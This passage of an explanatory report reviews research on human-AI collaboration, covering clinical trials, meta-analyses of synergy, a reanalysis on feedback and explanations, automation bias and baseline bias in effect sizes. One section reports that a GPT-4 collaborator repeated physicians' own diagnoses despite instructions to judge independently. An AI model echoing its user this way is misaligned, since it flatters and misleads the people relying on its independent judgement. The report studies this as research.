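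### Healthcare

Medicine has the largest body of relevant trials, and their results seem at first to contradict the shortfall. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025, covering both older and generative AI. In 121 of them (86%), the findings favoured the combination of clinician and AI.

The 86% figure depends heavily on what the studies counted as success. A positive finding could mean higher accuracy, faster work or simply that clinicians liked the system. More than a third of the positive findings came from studies that never directly compared clinicians with and without AI. Strong and colleagues conducted a scoping review, which maps the research in a field and does not estimate an average effect, and they warn against reading the 86% as a measure of effectiveness.

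Studies that made a comparison usually used the clinician as the baseline. Of 88 studies of diagnosis, 67 compared clinicians alone with clinicians using AI, and 36 of those also reported how the AI did alone. A study can therefore count as positive even if the AI alone would have done better than the clinicians using it.

*Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, an analysis of 52 clinical studies, found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that the team "rarely achieves full complementarity", meaning that it rarely outperforms both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Junior clinicians benefited more than senior ones. Clinicians also gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they made their own judgement first.

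For some uses, the only sensible baseline is a clinician working alone. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in which clinical officers treated real patients with or without help from a language model. Expert reviewers rated the records of 2,000 visits. The odds of an appropriate recorded diagnosis were 74% higher with the model's help, and treatment plans improved by a similar amount.

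### One set of cases, tested twice

A small trial by Goh and colleagues, published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2024, became a well-known early example of the shortfall. Fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All of them could use conventional resources, and half could also use a language model. Graders scored the reasoning as well as the final diagnosis. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unassisted physicians.

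In this trial, the combination showed no clear gain even over physicians alone. The physicians had access to a language model that gave better answers, but they barely benefited from it. One proposed explanation was that they lacked skill and experience in prompting such models.

Some of the same researchers ran a follow-up study with the same cases and scoring scheme. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 physicians a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a collaborator. The physician and the AI each assessed the case. The system then set out where they agreed and disagreed and commented on each diagnosis. One group saw the AI's assessment before giving their own, and the other saw it afterwards.

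| | Goh and colleagues (medians) | Everett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 74% | 75% |
| Physicians with AI | 76% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) |
| AI alone | 92% | 87% (median 89.5%) |

Physicians using the new workflow did clearly better than physicians working without AI and nearly as well as the AI alone, with no sign of synergy. The remaining gap was not statistically significant, but the AI's score was based on only 30 responses, so the study could have missed a real difference of a few points.

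Everett and colleagues credit the improvement to the collaborative design, since the underlying model was no more accurate than in the earlier trial. Familiarity with generative AI may also have helped, as 32% of participants in the first trial had never used it, compared with 8% in the second. The two trials ran at different times with different physicians, so comparing them does not show how much each factor contributed.

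The transcripts show a problem that older AI systems did not have. When physicians entered their own answers first, the AI tended to repeat them despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An AI that repeats its user's answers shares more of the user's mistakes, which reduces the potential for synergy.

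Access to the AI could also do harm. Among physicians who saw the AI's output second, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

### When there is little left for the person to correct

*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, published in July 2026, breaks its results down by case, which most of the reviews above do not. It tested intermediate and senior physicians on 40 cases of rare bone and joint diseases, with and without help from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A group counted as right on a case if more than half of its diagnoses were correct.

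Before they had any help, the senior physicians were right on 23 cases and the intermediate physicians on 16. The model was right on 36, including every case that either group got right. Everyone missed the other four, so even a perfect method of choosing between the model's answer and a group's majority view could not have got more than 36 right.

With the model's help, the senior physicians rose to 33 cases and the intermediate physicians to 27. These are large gains, but both groups still finished below the model. Counting majorities leaves out individual physicians who were right when most of their colleagues were wrong, so there may have been a little more to gain than the totals suggest. Still, much of the shortfall here came from physicians not adopting the model's correct answers.

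Physicians and language models can have complementary knowledge. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, researchers combined diagnoses from physicians and models on more than 2,000 written cases. The mixed groups were more accurate than individual physicians, single models, groups of physicians and groups of models. People can therefore add useful knowledge to generative AI, despite the negative average in the meta-analysis. However, combining diagnoses from a group is different from having one person accept or reject one model's advice.

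### The models in the experiments are old

Experiments take a long time to reach print, and AutoAnalysis accepts only peer-reviewed work. Everett and colleagues recruited their physicians between December 2024 and January 2025, and the paper came out in 2026. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* reports a trial at Kyoto University Hospital in which physicians edited AI-written discharge documents in February and March 2025. It appeared in October 2026, about nineteen months later. AutoAnalysis adds papers to the average sooner after publication, but it cannot shorten the delay before publication. As a result, some of the studies that GPT-6 Astra read in 2026 measured how well people work with GPT-4.

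The delay can change which partner is better. *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Radiologists' Diagnostic Performance*, from February 2026, compared readers of brain scans with ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Board-certified radiologists' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 69.3% of cases, against 50.4% for Claude, although the models also received written radiology reports that the readers did not. Trainees scored 48.0%, about level with the models. A model from late 2026 could well change the order for both groups.

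The effect on synergy is hard to predict. Stronger models will be the better partner on more tasks, and so far combinations have had larger losses when the AI was the better partner. But people may learn to accept a stronger model's answers more often, which would bring synergy up toward zero. Synergy would be positive only if people also caught the model's errors, and a 2025 model already made very few on tasks like the 40 orthopedic cases.

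## The view that experiments gave people no chance to learn

To catch a model's errors, people need some idea of when it is likely to be wrong. They can learn this from how its earlier answers turned out, but most of the experiments behind the 2024 average did not show participants those outcomes. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* that this makes the average too pessimistic. They reanalyzed the same 74 papers, recording how much opportunity each experiment gave participants to learn about the task, the AI and their own ability. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the reanalysis in October 2026. Its central conclusion, according to idw's press release *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), is "The potential of human–AI collaboration is underestimated."

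### What participants could find out

Two of the researchers independently coded each of the 370 experimental conditions. In the typical condition, participants worked through 30 cases (the median) in a single session, without practice beforehand or outcome feedback (being told the correct answer after each case). Of the 370 effect sizes, 332 come from single sessions, 272 from conditions without feedback, and 155 from conditions that offered practice. All 370 come from laboratory or online studies rather than routine work.

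Only 10 of the 74 papers included a condition with feedback, and none compared people who received it with people who did not. Seven of the ten reported only an average over all cases, which combines participants' first attempts with those they made after any learning.

Thirty cases give participants little to learn from, even with feedback. Suppose a participant who gets 70% of cases right alone works with an AI that gets 80% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. Over 30 cases the AI will get three more right on average, but someone who kept a perfect tally of both scores would still find the AI tied or behind about 23% of the time. Learning which kinds of case the AI gets wrong takes longer, since 30 cases spread evenly over five kinds leave only six of each. Participants who get no feedback cannot tally either score.

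Most designs also made it hard for people to judge their own ability. For 236 of the 370 effect sizes, participants saw the AI's output before they had decided on an answer. People who get feedback in such a design learn how good the AI is, but they never find out what they would have answered without the AI.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline make a related criticism in *Underspecified human decision experiments considered harmful* (2025). As Berger and colleagues summarize it, many studies of human-AI decisions give participants too little information to identify the best response. For example, if an AI labels a hotel review fake and the participant leans towards genuine, whether the participant should defer depends on how often each of them is right about such reviews. Even an ideal reasoner who knew neither rate could not work out what to do.

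This criticism weakens the usual explanation of the shortfall more than the evidence that the shortfall exists. A researcher who withheld the AI's track record cannot conclude that participants relied on it irrationally. But whatever the cause, the combination still got fewer cases right than the better partner.

Older evidence also suggests that an experiment's format affects how competent people appear. Berger and colleagues cite research in which people who learned a task's probabilities by seeing many cases made decisions close to what probability theory recommends. People who only read a description of the task did worse. A typical human-AI experiment is more like reading a description, because participants get instructions and some advice but never see the results.

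### How the reanalysis works

Berger and colleagues used robust Bayesian meta-regression to test whether synergy was higher in conditions with feedback. This method fits many models, whereas an ordinary meta-regression fits one. The models differ in whether they include an effect of feedback, an average effect or publication bias. The method averages their estimates, giving more weight to models that account better for the data.

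A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. A factor of 1 favours neither hypothesis, and a factor below 1 favours the second. By convention, a factor from 1 to 3 is weak evidence for the first, 3 to 10 is moderate, and above 10 is strong. Someone who started with even odds that feedback matters and then saw a Bayes factor of 21 in favour should end up about 95% sure that it does.

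In the table below, the Bayes factor compares the hypothesis that synergy differs from zero with the hypothesis that it is zero. Each 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability, if the models' assumptions hold. The estimates come from models that assume there is an effect, so the Bayes factors are needed to judge whether there is one.

| Conditions | Effect sizes | Synergy (g) and 95% credible interval | Bayes factor | Interval includes zero? |
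|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, no feedback | 272 | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 1.4 | At its upper end |
| All, feedback | 98 | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | 0.92 | Yes |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 17.1 | No |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | 4.0 | Yes |
| No explanations, no feedback | 124 | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | 0.47 | Yes |
| Feedback, no explanations | 74 | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) | 0.44 | Yes |

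Across all the studies, feedback was associated with higher synergy, but the evidence is weak. The estimated difference is 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69), with a Bayes factor of 2.4. The evidence is much stronger in conditions where the AI explained its answers, with a difference of 0.60 (0 to 0.94) and a Bayes factor of 21. Without explanations, the Bayes factor of 0.59 slightly favours no difference.

Only the interval for explanations without feedback clearly excludes zero, and that estimate is a loss. The gain for explanations with feedback has moderate support, but its interval runs from a small loss to a medium gain, so the researchers write that they "tend to find" positive synergy there.

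The method also makes the original shortfall look less certain. In conditions without feedback, which make up nearly three-quarters of the data, the evidence barely favours a loss over no effect (Bayes factor 1.4). The 2024 analysis, by contrast, put the overall loss at −0.23 with a p-value of 0.005. The Bayesian models probably explain part of the difference, because their starting assumptions pull estimates towards zero and they allow for publication bias.

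### Why an explanation might need feedback

The usual argument for explanations is that people cannot correct an AI if they cannot tell when it is wrong. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) makes this argument about domain experts, who cannot use their knowledge if they have no way to assess a prediction. An explanation might list the facts that most influenced the AI's answer, state the rule it applied or show similar past cases.

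Berger and colleagues add that people have to learn how far to rely on an explanation. Suppose an AI highlights the words that led it to call a hotel review fake. A participant who is told after each review whether it was fake may notice that the AI is usually right when it highlights vague praise and often wrong when it highlights exclamation marks, and so learn which labels to doubt. Without that feedback, the highlighted words can look as convincing when the AI is wrong as when it is right.

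On this account, the explanation draws attention to a few relevant features, and the feedback shows whether those features are reliable. Over many cases, people learn how good they and the AI are, both overall and on particular kinds of case. Synergy depends on knowing how good each is on particular kinds of case, because someone who knows only that the AI is better overall has no reason to override it.

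### Earlier findings on explanations

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference. In the supplement to the preprint, synergy was −0.25 (95% confidence interval −0.43 to −0.06) across 142 effect sizes with explanations and −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) across 228 without. Displaying the AI's confidence, such as "85% sure", made no significant difference either. Synergy was −0.12 with it (101 effect sizes) and −0.29 without (269). They suggested that researchers might focus less on explanations and confidence and more on the type of task, the division of labor and how good each partner is alone.

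The two findings on explanations are compatible. If explanations help people who get feedback and harm people who do not, an average over both groups can hide the difference. Weighting Berger and colleagues' two estimates by their numbers of effect sizes gives (24 × 0.30 − 148 × 0.31) / 172, or about −0.22, close to the 2024 figure of −0.25. Vaccaro and colleagues had suspected that study features interact, such as explanations with the type of AI, but had too few studies to test this. Berger and colleagues suggest that displaying the AI's confidence could help people learn as explanations do, but their meta-regressions cover only explanations.

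An earlier review, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), also found little benefit from explanations. It pooled results from nine papers on classification tasks. People who saw explained AI advice did clearly better than people working alone (0.59, interval 0.39 to 0.79). But in the 11 comparisons between advice with and without an explanation, the explanation added only 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30). These comparisons were between groups in the same experiment, so they are better evidence about explanations than comparisons between different experiments. The effects varied a good deal, and the researchers expected the true effect in a new study to fall between −0.59 and 0.74.

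Schemmer and colleagues excluded experiments in which the same people worked under several conditions, because what participants learned in one condition could distort their results in the next. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of an explanation, but it treats learning as a source of error, while Berger and colleagues think learning is what researchers should study.

The 2026 update on generative AI was more favourable to explanations, which were associated with greater human augmentation (p = 0.002) but not with greater synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues ran many such tests without correcting for multiple comparisons and describe the results as exploratory. A chatbot's explanation is also often a fluent argument for its answer, unlike a list of the features a model used. If the AI is the better partner, an argument that merely persuades people to accept more of its answers will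 raise their scores without producing synergy.

### How well the learning explanation holds up

The main weakness of the reanalysis is that it compares different experiments. Researchers who gave feedback may also have chosen different tasks, AI systems or participants, and feedback is the only study feature in each model. The type of task is unlikely to explain the result, since all but one of the listed tasks with feedback are decision tasks, where losses are usually larger. The relative accuracy of the partners is a more plausible explanation.

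In their 2020 experiments, Bansal and colleagues gave participants both feedback and explanations, but the AI was also about as accurate as its users. The gain over both partners might therefore have come from the even match, the feedback or both. The reanalysis lists only five papers that combine feedback with explanations, including the one that reports these experiments.

In the 2024 data, average synergy was about 1.0 higher when people were the better partner than when the AI was. Among conditions with explanations, the gap between those with and without feedback was 0.60. By a rough calculation, relative accuracy could explain that whole gap if people were the better partner about 60 percentage points more often in the conditions with feedback. An imbalance that large is possible with 24 effect sizes from a handful of papers, and a smaller one would explain part of the gap. Berger and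 colleagues could check this with their existing data by adding which partner was better to the model.

The reanalysis does not directly test the claim that explanations help only when people get feedback. The researchers modelled conditions with and without explanations separately, and found strong evidence of an effect of feedback in one group and none in the other, but this does not establish that the effect differs between the groups. Among conditions with feedback, the intervals for those with explanations (−0.18 to 0.48) and those without (−0.41 to 0.28) overlap for most of their length.

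Some individual experiments also fit the proposed mechanism badly. In one study that Schemmer and colleagues reviewed, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years, helped by an AI that gave decision rules for its predictions. They did worse than people without help, the most negative result in that comparison. Berger and colleagues list the same task as one with feedback and explanations. Schemmer and colleagues also cite Bansal and colleagues' experiments as evidence that explanations can make people more likely to follow wrong suggestions, although participants there received feedback too. Thirty or so cases may be too few for feedback to counteract a persuasive explanation, but if so, it is harder to credit feedback with the higher synergy in other short experiments.

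The number of effect sizes with explanations is also in doubt. The reanalysis has 172, while the supplement to the 2024 preprint has 142. Berger and colleagues say they took this coding from the 2024 team's open data, and neither paper explains the extra 30. The 2024 team may have revised its coding after the preprint, or someone may have applied a broader definition of an explanation. Schemmer and colleagues, for example, counted a displayed confidence level as an explanation, whereas Vaccaro and colleagues coded it separately. Reclassifying 30 effect sizes would matter little in a group of 148 but could greatly change a group of 24. The preprint of the reanalysis also has a smaller inconsistency, since its supplement lists eleven papers with feedback but its text says ten.

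### Feedback outside the laboratory

Even if feedback produces synergy, many jobs provide little of it. A radiologist may not hear for months whether a shadow on a scan was cancer, and may never hear about patients who went to another hospital. A bank does not find out whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid their loans. An experiment without feedback resembles such work fairly well, so the shortfall it measures could also occur on the job. Other jobs provide quick and complete feedback. A weather forecaster knows by the next day whether it rained, and a programmer can run the code to see whether it works.

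Real jobs also last much longer than 30 cases. Someone who uses the same system for a year might learn its weaknesses even from patchy feedback, but they might also check its output less as they grow used to it being right. Nearly all the 2024 data come from single sessions, so they cannot show which tendency is stronger.

### What a direct test would need

An experiment could settle much of this by randomly assigning only some participants to receive feedback, while giving everyone the same task and AI. None of the 74 papers included such an experiment. Berger and colleagues cite *Impact of model interpretability and outcome feedback on trust in AI* (2024), by Ahn and colleagues, as an example of an experiment that varies feedback. The outcome in its title is trust, but people can trust an AI more without getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

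A direct test need not be large. If feedback raised assisted participants' scores by as much as the estimated 0.60, an experiment with about 45 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting it. Having the same chance of detecting the overall difference of 0.34 would take about 140 people per group. Showing that feedback works better with explanations than without them would take considerably more people, because it requires comparing two differences.

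The people working alone should receive feedback too. Feedback can teach people the task itself, such as what a fake review looks like, as well as when to trust the AI. If only the assisted group received it, some of their gain could come from learning the task, which would have helped them just as much without the AI.

The blog post *AI self-replacement* (redasadki.me, 2026) describes a randomized trial with medical students that ran for most of a semester. It reports that students who had AI from the start did no better than the AI alone, and that only those who had developed their clinical reasoning before using it achieved synergy. This fits the idea that people need to learn before they can add anything to an AI's answers. But the trial concerned training in medicine, not feedback on the AI's answers, and a secondhand summary is weak evidence about either.

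The researchers who did the reanalysis acknowledge that whether any of this applies to generative AI is an open question. They suggest that a chatbot could make it easier to give people personal feedback and explanations. Inge Molenaar of Radboud University, quoted in the same blog post, expects fluent AI output to have the opposite effect, because it lacks the cues that normally prompt people to evaluate what they read. Vaccaro and colleagues report no result for outcome feedback in their 2026 update, which could have provided some first evidence. They also do not cite the reanalysis, which had appeared as a preprint the year before.

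## The view that average performance is the wrong test

A combination that scores below the better partner can still be the right choice, even if practice and feedback never close the gap. Average accuracy counts every error equally and measures nothing else. A hospital choosing between an AI system and a radiologist who uses it also cares, for example, about how many of the errors are missed cancers and who is accountable to the patient for them.

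### Rare errors with high costs

In the peer review that Nature Human Behaviour published, one referee argued that the original manuscript's test overlooked the main reason for keeping people in high-stakes work. Algorithms can already beat people on average at reading scans or making predictions for bail decisions. People stay involved anyway, the referee wrote, "because we are worried about tail performance", meaning unusual cases in which an AI might fail badly. Errors at a rate of 1% or even 0.1% can also cripple a software system, so it can make sense for a programmer to check an AI's code even if the AI writes better code on average. The referee expected combinations to beat the better partner only rarely as AI improved, but did not think this would end human-AI collaboration.

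The less accurate option can be better. Suppose an AI working alone makes an error in 5% of cases, including a catastrophic error in 1% of all cases. When a person checks its answers, the combination makes an error in 7% of cases, but a catastrophic one in only 0.2%. An ordinary error does 1 unit of harm and a catastrophic error does 100.

| | Ordinary errors | Catastrophic errors | Expected cost per case |
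|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 4% × 1 = 0.04 | 1% × 100 = 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Combination | 6.8% × 1 = 0.068 | 0.2% × 100 = 0.20 | 0.268 |

An experiment that scored accuracy would record negative synergy here, because the combination gets 93% of cases right and the AI gets 95%. Yet the combination's errors cause only about a quarter as much loss. With these error rates, the combination has the smaller loss whenever a catastrophic error is more than 3.5 times as bad as an ordinary one, not only when it is 100 times as bad. The table leaves out the person's time. The check reduces the loss by 0.772 units per case, so it is worthwhile only if the time it takes is a smaller loss than about three-quarters of an ordinary error.

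Vaccaro and colleagues accept the referee's point. They recommend composite measures that account for how likely and how serious each kind of error is, as the table does. They also acknowledge that many of the experiments report a single figure for overall accuracy.

They add that human augmentation, which compares the human-AI combination with the person alone, also suits high-stakes settings. But this changes only the baseline, not how performance is scored. If a doctor using AI gets more cases right overall but misses more of the dangerous ones, augmentation measured by accuracy will still be positive.

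The meta-analyses cannot show how often the less accurate option would be the better choice, because their pooled estimates do not separate severe errors from minor ones. The 2024 coding scheme has no entry for error severity, and the 2026 update reports no results by severity, though individual experiments may have recorded it.

Most experiments are also too small to measure rare errors. With the median of 30 cases, an AI that makes a catastrophic error 1% of the time would make none in about 74% of experiments. Reliably distinguishing a 1% rate from a 0.2% rate would take roughly 1,500 cases in each condition. Researchers who want to study serious errors with fewer cases have to plant errors or choose cases the AI is known to get wrong.

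### Laws and values that require a person

Where law or policy rules out using the AI alone, the relevant measure is human augmentation. Its 2024 average of 0.64 suggests that giving people the AI usually helps them, at least on the outcomes researchers measured. Synergy still matters to the people who write the rules, because a negative value indicates how much the requirement may reduce accuracy.

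Legally requiring human oversight does not guarantee that it helps. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite a 2022 survey by Green of 41 government policies that require human oversight of algorithms. Green concluded that people are largely unable to perform the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies can legitimize flawed systems and create a false sense of security. Fink (2024) applies this argument to Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which calls for effective human oversight.

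Another referee for Nature Human Behaviour argued that some decisions may always need a person because good performance on a chosen measure can conflict with human values. The referee's example was the COVID-19 shutdowns, which improved the environment by confining people to their homes. An AI that scored policies only by their effect on the climate might recommend something similar or more extreme. In response, Vaccaro and colleagues added cases in which AI "does not align with human values" to their reasons for measuring augmentation.

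This argument has little bearing on most of the experiments in the meta-analysis, because the right answer, such as whether a hotel review is fake, does not depend on anyone's values. It is stronger for bail decisions, because even a perfect prediction of who will reoffend does not determine how much risk justifies holding someone in jail.

Margondai and colleagues distinguish between setting goals and checking output, both of which people often call "judgment". Someone who decides how to weigh liberty against public safety does not have to predict better than the AI. But someone who approves or rejects the AI's individual predictions is checking its output, and the measured shortfall is directly relevant to that work.

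### Time, accountability and skill

Vaccaro and colleagues also encourage researchers to report completion time and financial cost. These could count for or against combining humans and AI, since a person using AI may work faster than a person alone but will usually be slower and more expensive than the AI alone.

Accountability is another reason to keep a person involved. A doctor or judge can explain a decision and take responsibility for it, but only if they understand it. Margondai and colleagues describe a standard called meaningful human control, which requires that an outcome be traceable to someone who properly understood the system. Having a person sign off on the AI's answers does not meet that standard.

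Effects on skill are harder to assess. An organization that fully automates a task may have nobody left who can do it when the system fails. Keeping people involved gives them some practice, but relying on AI could weaken their skills. Vaccaro and colleagues caution in their 2026 update that their estimates do not establish how collaboration affects learning or skill retention.

The best-known field evidence comes from a 2025 colonoscopy study that Margondai and colleagues discuss. After clinics introduced AI assistance, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4%. However, the study covered only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. Reviews of classroom studies, by contrast, found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. Regular practice without AI is a more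 direct way to protect skill than a human-AI combination. Margondai and colleagues recommend such practice, citing pilots' recurrent training in manual flying.

### Whether people notice the errors

In the worked example, the person eliminates four-fifths of the AI's catastrophic errors. Experiments in which the AI gives wrong advice suggest that this is optimistic, because people often rely too much on such advice, which researchers call automation bias.

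Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the design. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These figures do not show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions.

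A study published in *Radiology* in July 2026 included that comparison and used a commercial tool's own errors. According to *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, the participants were ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme with a median of 14 years' experience. They read the mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that, among cancers the tool missed, the median share readers found fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. It also reports that, among healthy cases where the tool raised a false alarm, the share readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%.

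On the cases the tool got wrong, its help reduced false alarms, which mainly lead to extra tests, but increased missed cancers. Automation bias may not be the whole explanation, because readers who simply marked fewer suspicious areas in the second round would also have found fewer cancers and cleared more healthy cases. Eye-tracking showed that readers looked only slightly less at images with cancers the tool had missed (0.44 fixations per second, compared with 0.47).

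The *Radiology* study comes close to measuring severe errors separately, because it reports missed cancers apart from false alarms. The reported results do not include an overall score for the tool alone, but by definition it would have found none of the cancers it missed. Readers using the tool found 39% of those cancers, so they still prevented some severe errors, though far fewer than when they read independently and found 71%.

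A check that misses most catastrophic errors can still be worth having. If the person in the worked example caught only 39% of the AI's catastrophic errors, and the total error rate stayed at 7%, the expected cost would rise from 0.268 to about 0.67, still well below the AI's 1.04. The greater danger is that the person causes new catastrophic errors by overruling correct answers. Catching 39% of errors that occur in 1% of cases prevents a catastrophe in 0.39% of cases. A person who introduced a catastrophic error in just 0.4% of the other 99% of cases would cancel out that benefit.

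In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), both members of the American public and cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. The study did not test whether people notice something the AI fails to mention, as they would need to when it misses a cancer.

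How easily wrong advice sways people depends on who they are and what they are doing. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports on brain scans in which the AI had marked aneurysms that were not there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as clear without the AI and 23% with it, while very experienced readers rated 63% as clear either way. In a study from Milan, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome.

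Training does not remove the problem. NEJM Clinician summarizes a randomized trial in which 44 physicians, each with 20 hours of AI training, worked through six invented cases. About 70% chose to consult ChatGPT. The group whose ChatGPT suggestions contained planted, clinically significant errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the group whose suggestions were error-free.

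It is unclear how well these results apply to rare errors. The simulated AI in the 2023 mammography study was wrong in 30% of the cases after the first ten, compared with 5% in the worked example. People may be less alert when errors are rare. Margondai and colleagues cite research showing that attention declines when people monitor systems that seldom fail. They also cite an experiment in which recruiters with a better AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. But some catastrophic errors, such as a drug dose ten times too high, may be easier to spot than a slightly wrong rating.

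An experiment that reports only average accuracy could favour an arrangement that makes people worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgment. Yet in the analysis of 52 clinical studies, clinicians gained more from AI when they did not judge the case first.

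Margondai and colleagues suggest testing human oversight directly by slipping known errors into ordinary work and recording how many the reviewers catch. They also want regulators to set measurable standards, such as a minimum detection rate, instead of only requiring that a person be involved. To judge whether human review reduces harm overall, an organization would also need to know how often reviewers turn a correct answer into a serious error.

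## How the baseline and the pooling shape the estimate

Even where average accuracy is the right test, the size of the 2024 estimate of −0.23 depends on three choices Vaccaro and colleagues made. They compared each human-AI combination with the human or the AI alone, whichever did better in that experiment, measured the gap in standard deviations, and averaged the results over very different tasks. The choice of baseline also affects how people interpret the estimate.

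### Below the better partner, but seldom below both

Vaccaro and colleagues sometimes word their result in a way that encourages the misreading that people and AI do worse together than either does alone. In the discussion section of the 2024 paper, they write that the combinations did "worse than either the human alone or the AI alone", and in the 2026 update they write that the combinations "underperformed either humans or AI working alone". They state the result correctly elsewhere in both papers. In the review file that Nature Human Behaviour published, a referee asked for a chart label that named "the better of the human or AI alone" as the baseline, and Vaccaro and colleagues adopted it.

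The 2024 gaps of 0.23 below the better partner and 1.14 above the worse one add up to about 1.4 standard deviations, so the average combination was roughly five-sixths of the way from the worse partner to the better. (This is approximate, because each gap comes from a separate statistical model.)

The group's first count, in the supplement to *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-AI Systems*, covered 79 results. The combination beat both partners in 30 and did worse than both in 9. In the other 40, it scored between them or, to the nearest percentage point, level with one of them. One of the 9 results where it did worse than both came from a fraud-prediction task on which people alone got 62% right, the AI 57% and the combination 51%.

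The average gain of 0.30 over the AI alone combines two opposite results, which are reported separately in the supplement to the preprint by Vaccaro and colleagues. Combinations beat the AI by 2.20 when people were better than the AI, but fell 0.53 short of it when the AI was better.

If an organization had to adopt a single rule for every task in the 2024 data, always combining people and AI would beat always using people alone by an average of 0.64, and would probably beat always using the AI alone, by 0.30. It would lose by 0.23 to a rule that picks the better partner for each task, but following that rule requires knowing which partner is better, which usually means testing both.

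### Picking the winner from noisy scores

Vaccaro and colleagues use the same scores to identify the better partner and to set the baseline. The higher score can belong to the partner that is actually worse, and even when it doesn't, it tends to be partly due to luck, which sets the baseline too high. This makes combinations look slightly worse than they are.

Suppose the people, the AI and the combination are all equally good. Suppose also that each score is an average over n participants, whose individual scores have a standard deviation of 1. Each average then has a standard error of 1/√n. One of the two partners will usually come out ahead by chance, and the higher of their two scores will exceed the true value by an average of 1/√(πn). The combination has only one score, so it gets no such boost. The expected result is

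expected g = −1/√(πn) ≈ −0.56/√n

although the true synergy is zero. With 50 people behind each score, the bias is −0.08.

The bias shrinks quickly if one partner really is better, because chance then rarely changes which partner scores higher. The table gives the expected bias in g for different true gaps between the partners, in standard deviations.

| True gap between partners | 10 people per score | 50 people per score | 200 people per score |
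|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.18 | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| 0.2 | −0.10 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | −0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The partners differed by about 1.4 on average in the 2024 data, so this kind of luck probably accounts for very little of the −0.23. The comparison with the worse partner has the opposite bias, so 1.14 is slightly too high. Human augmentation doesn't have this bias because its baseline is always the person.

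Chance in the selection of cases can matter more than chance in the selection of people. Suppose an AI that is right 80% of the time in general answers the same 30 cases for every participant. Its score on those cases will typically be off by about 7 percentage points in either direction, however many people take part. If people alone also score 80%, the higher of the two scores will be about 2.9 points too high on average. If participants' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, this biases the effect size by −0.29, which is larger in magnitude than the pooled estimate.

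This bias, too, depends on the partners being closely matched. If one is truly 10 points better, the bias falls to about −0.03. It disappears if researchers fix the AI's accuracy in advance, as in the nutrition task with its simulated AI. It matters only for predicting performance on new cases, since the AI did have the higher score on the 30 cases tested. The confidence interval around −0.23 does not account for the uncertainty that comes from testing on a limited number of cases. Vaccaro and colleagues note that some studies measured accuracy on as few as 15 images and others on as many as 500, and that their weights reflect only the variation between participants.

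If using the higher scorer as the baseline caused much of the shortfall, losses should be most common where the partners are evenly matched, but the early count shows the opposite. In ten of its percentage results, the person and the AI were within three points of each other, and in the worst of these the combination still reached 99% of the better partner's score. The largest losses came from a task about editing food ingredients, where people alone scored 17%, the AI 75% and the combinations 33% and 35%. Luck can't plausibly explain a gap of 40 points. Real gains could still be hiding a small bias in the evenly matched results.

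Researchers can avoid the problem by using one set of cases to decide which partner is better and another to compare that partner with the combination.

### What counts as a large loss

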